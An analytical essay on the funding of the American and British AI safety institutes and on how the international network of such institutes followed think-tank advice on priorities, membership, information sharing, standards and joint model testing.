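In November 2026 ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That ratio fits the British plan of £60 million a year, about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and evidently leaves out the extra £120 million. If the British institute receives that money over three years, its budget will be about 13 times the American one, double the gap in the CSIS figures. The US centre had also lost staff, and OpenAI, whose models it tests, had asked policymakers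 to give the centre more money and support.

A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the centre a basis in law and authorise raising its funding to $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Authorisation only sets an amount that Congress may provide, and the centre cannot spend the money until Congress appropriates it in separate legislation.

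Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for all the work the bill would give the centre. He proposed and then withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, which would have exceeded the British plan as it stood that June. He explained, as quoted in Roll Call, that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the funding level to endanger the bill.

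The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, again because the right number was unclear. A larger budget would therefore not guarantee the centre a technical staff like the British institute's. Its funding would still depend on yearly decisions in Congress, which CFG identified in 2024 as the main weakness of the American institute's funding.

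## What the analysts advised the international network to do, and what it did

The Seoul statement of May 2024 listed things the network might do, such as coordinating research and exchanging evaluations, but set no goals or procedures. Three organisations offered advice in the weeks before the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. CSIS answered nine questions about the network's aims, workings and place among other international bodies. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for IAPS, Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a formal structure with different classes of member. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published *Weaving a Safety Net* and summarised it in *Safer together*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site.

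### Priorities

CSIS advised members to complete a few achievable projects before taking on more, because they had little spare capacity and the law might prevent them from sharing sensitive information about models. It recommended that they first agree on a research agenda, if possible in San Francisco, and then develop a common approach to testing. Members should at least agree on what terms such as "red-teaming" mean, though they would not all need the same tests.

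Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed that the network choose topics that are urgent and important for safety, suit the institutes' technical skills, and benefit from collaboration between institutes. They thought evaluations, information sharing and standards met all three criteria. On standards, they mainly recommended work on safety frameworks, in which companies explain what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish these, but there was little agreement on what they should contain. The institutes could test which precautions reduce risk and work out how to check that companies keep their promises.

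The criteria help exclude unsuitable topics but do not rank the three that remain. The order CSIS suggested was probably more useful for an institute with a dozen staff.

The Future Society was more ambitious and wanted members to consider recognising one another's evaluations, so that a company would not have to repeat the same test in several countries, and to prepare a joint response to AI incidents. It also saw advantages in institutes specialising, but warned that an institute relying on a partner for critical safety work would be vulnerable if political changes ended the cooperation.

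### Leadership and membership

CSIS wanted members' influence to match their contributions of money, time and expertise, which would probably put the US and UK in charge. It urged the US to seek to lead the network and to earn that role by committing resources. Its argument rested partly on American interests, so other members had less reason to find that part persuasive. CSIS said the network would shape practices that mostly affected American companies, and that membership gave the US direct contact with the EU AI Office.

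Adan, Guest and Araujo preferred three tiers of membership. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would join working groups but not vote. Observers could include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies. A small secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for the UK and US, and one to three rotating seats for other core members.

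The Future Society compared three ways to host a secretariat for the network. Rotating it among members would spread influence but interrupt long-term work. Basing it permanently in one country would provide continuity, though other members might suspect bias. The UN or OECD could offer credibility, legal protection and a fair way to share costs, but their procedures might slow the network down and draw attention away from the most advanced models.

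Under the CSIS plan, Kenya would have remained a member and contributed in specialised ways while the US, UK and Singapore took on more responsibility. CSIS also suggested a minimum level of expertise and capacity for new members, but Kenya had already joined. Under the IAPS tiers, Kenya would probably have been a non-voting associate because it had no institute in 2024. Either plan would have given Kenya less say than the consensus system in use at the time.

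CSIS did not discuss whether China should join the network. A test of technical capacity would not settle the question, since China could easily pass it. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested associate membership for the Chinese government, so that members could work with it on safety without committing to cooperate on subjects such as human rights. If that was unacceptable, they suggested admitting individual scientists or institutions as observers. Their candidates included a governance institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built a widely used platform for evaluating models. The Future Society recommended contact with an AI centre run by China and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

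CSIS did not address company membership either. Adan, Guest and Araujo of IAPS would admit companies only as observers, in working groups that needed their expertise, and only if they honoured their existing safety commitments. Companies would not necessarily have a place in a group deciding the network's priorities. They also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, because the network could not pressure companies to grant it and companies might not want to give a regulator such as the EU AI Office the same access.

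The workshop that Ziosi and colleagues summarised had raised the possibility of regional institutes for countries without their own. The Future Society cited the EU's membership as a model and proposed early contact with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The EU is an imperfect example, because France is also a separate member of the network and Germany decided in 2026 to create its own institute.

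### What the British and American institutes should share

Much of the information an institute holds is either a company's secret or useful to an attacker. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the other institutes. Sharing could reduce conflicting demands on companies, build trust among members and help more institutes do advanced research. But companies that feared for their secrets could stop cooperating, and each additional recipient would increase the chance of a leak to a rival state or a criminal group.

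Thurnherr asks whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information by default. If either is yes, it should withhold the information from the network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute should decide case by case.

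| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Preliminary research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold from the network |

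Test methods are difficult to classify because an evaluator often has to draw out a dangerous ability in order to measure it, and the same technique could help someone misuse the model. Test results move from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" once the company releases the model, when sharing them is less likely to damage the company's relationship with the institute.

This protects companies' trust but has a serious drawback for the other members, who might learn that a model was dangerous only after its release. Adan, Guest and Araujo recognised the same risks but wanted institutes to share some results because not all of them could test the models themselves. They adapted their list of low-risk information from Thurnherr's paper before the paper was published, so their agreement on that list is not independent support for it.

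Thurnherr also points out that too much sharing could create a "monoculture" in which all the institutes rely on the same methods and miss the same problems. The framework does not account for this risk, and Thurnherr says its broad categories need subdividing.

### Three routes to international standards

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards. She rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely people would trust them) and technical expertise.

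| Route | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global, through ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul signatories are a small group of fairly like-minded countries, so they could act quickly, but China and others might reject rules written largely by rich democracies. Most of their institutes would also need broader mandates and more staff. Talks between the US and China could build trust and ease dangerous competition, but they would leave out most of the world. American suspicion of China's role in standards organisations is the main obstacle, and China might not want to join a forum full of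 American allies.

The global route would use an existing committee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The committee had 39 participating countries when Fort wrote. This route offers the widest participation, but the committee usually revises its standards only every five years. Each country has one representative body, so the institutes could only advise. Fort thinks this advice could still be valuable, because national standards bodies often lack AI expertise and may depend too heavily on companies.

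The ratings are Fort's judgements, and some of her examples are debatable. For example, the NIST plan she cites lists interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, among the subjects that need more basic science before standardisation. Her proposal for common safety thresholds also conflicts with the IAPS advice, in which Adan, Guest and Araujo treat the acceptable level of risk as a question of values that the network should leave alone. Fort does not expect countries to choose a single route, and suggests that the Seoul signatories could draft standards and then submit them to the global committee.

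### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US chaired the network at first. In San Francisco the members adopted a mission statement and chose three priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. TIME reported $11 million in funding from governments and foundations for research on AI-generated content, including its use in fraud and child sexual abuse material.

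Just before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of one model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the safety of models in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the third exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

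Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in these exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second exercise, Singapore ran all the multilingual tests on its own platform, while Kenya's staff assessed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, Kenya designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

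Canada's position was similar, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues could not establish whether the two countries had chosen these roles. The division of work mattered in practice because automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institute best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili did not control the scoring tools.

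The network dropped the word "safety" from its name after its December 2025 meeting in San Diego, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted. The announcement described a "re-focus" on measurement and evaluation methods, with the UK as coordinator.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should define their objectives before testing, report their uncertainty, make their work reproducible and consider different languages and cultures. The open questions were whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test when resources are short, how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it, what information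 to share, and how flexible report templates should be.

That July the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It gives outside evaluators practical advice on choosing and running existing automated tests. For instance, evaluators should compare a sample of automated scores with human judgements, and they may need to adjust prompts to find out what a model can really do. The document does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards or studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, which are some of the most important subjects for safety. The members planned to give agents particular attention next.

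### Did the US withdraw from joint testing?

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) writes that the US "withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that the network's coordinating role had become "increasingly nominal". But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025.

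Both accounts can be partly right, because hosting a meeting and testing models together are different activities. The US co-led the pilot testing exercise but did not take part in the third. Whether it took part in the second is less clear. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues include the US in their count of participants, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the multilingual part of that exercise, does not list the US. The US may have joined only the cybersecurity part.

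The US nevertheless remained a member. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as attending a meeting of network directors in July 2025, the month the third exercise's results appeared. Rost mentions the withdrawal only in passing and gives no date or official announcement. The evidence supports saying that the US was absent from the third joint test, but not that it left the network or formally renounced a commitment. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later published exercise that it could have joined or missed.

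Rost's description of the network as nominal is also too strong. The US took part in the network's February consensus, which NIST says reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. The July guidance, which came out after Rost's paper, builds mainly on a NIST draft. The US thus influenced the network's methods considerably, even after missing a joint test.

### How far the network followed the advice

| Advice | Source | Record by late 2026 |
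|---|---|---|
| A few projects, then shared testing methods | CSIS | Followed: three joint tests, then guidance on evaluation |
| An early research agenda | CSIS | Partly followed: broad priorities in 2024, an agenda on AI-generated content in July 2025 |
| Meetings about every six months | CSIS | Roughly followed |
| American leadership | CSIS | The US chaired first; the UK coordinated in 2026 |
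| Three membership tiers | Adan, Guest and Araujo | Not adopted in any published document |
| Secretariat with permanent and rotating seats | Adan, Guest and Araujo | One country coordinates; no known joint secretariat |
| Joint funding for the network | Adan, Guest and Araujo | Money for research, but no known common budget |
| Agreement on companies' safety frameworks | Adan, Guest and Araujo | Not covered in the 2026 consensus or guidance |
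| Mutual recognition of evaluations | *Safer together* | No known arrangement |

These matches do not show that the studies influenced the network. Members had already mentioned best practices and joint evaluations in the Seoul statement, and the US government had announced in September 2024 that the San Francisco meeting would set priorities. Neither NIST nor UK AISI credits a think tank in its account of the later decisions.

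CSIS had hoped the United States would lead the network, but the UK became its coordinator, as CFG had expected. The choice still fits CSIS's principle that leadership should follow contributions, since the UK institute had a much larger budget than its US counterpart. Neither NIST nor UK AISI explains the choice, and UK AISI describes the role only for 2026, so the network may be moving towards a rotating coordinator.

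Some of the ten members have developed since 2024. Kenya now has an institute with a permanent team, and Australia contributed to the 2026 guidance through its own institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Both countries might now qualify for the core tier that IAPS proposed.

China is still not a member of the network, and no published list includes Chinese institutions as observers. NIST says that CAISI participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence", which makes American support for Chinese membership unlikely.

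Companies take part in the network but have no published formal status. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke on a panel in San Francisco, and industry representatives attended the meetings in San Diego and Seoul. The five open questions of February 2026 came out of discussions between members and industry. Institutes then wrote papers on three of them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Companies therefore had some part in shaping the network's agenda, which is the kind of role Adan, Guest and Araujo had wanted to limit.

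One of these papers, from the Canadian institute, says evaluators should be as transparent as possible but withhold dangerous test data and detailed methods for bypassing safeguards. Thurnherr has a similar concern about leaks, but in confidential exchanges between governments rather than in public reporting. The public record does not show what the institutes tell one another privately, but the British and American institutes did test an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. This fits the advice to keep such access outside the wider network.

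On standards, the network has come closest to Fort's first route, in which a small group writes guidance that it can finish quickly. Its guidance is voluntary and covers how to measure a model's abilities, but does not set a level of risk that would make a model unsafe to release. There is no published evidence that members have submitted it to ISO and IEC or used the network to negotiate standards with China.
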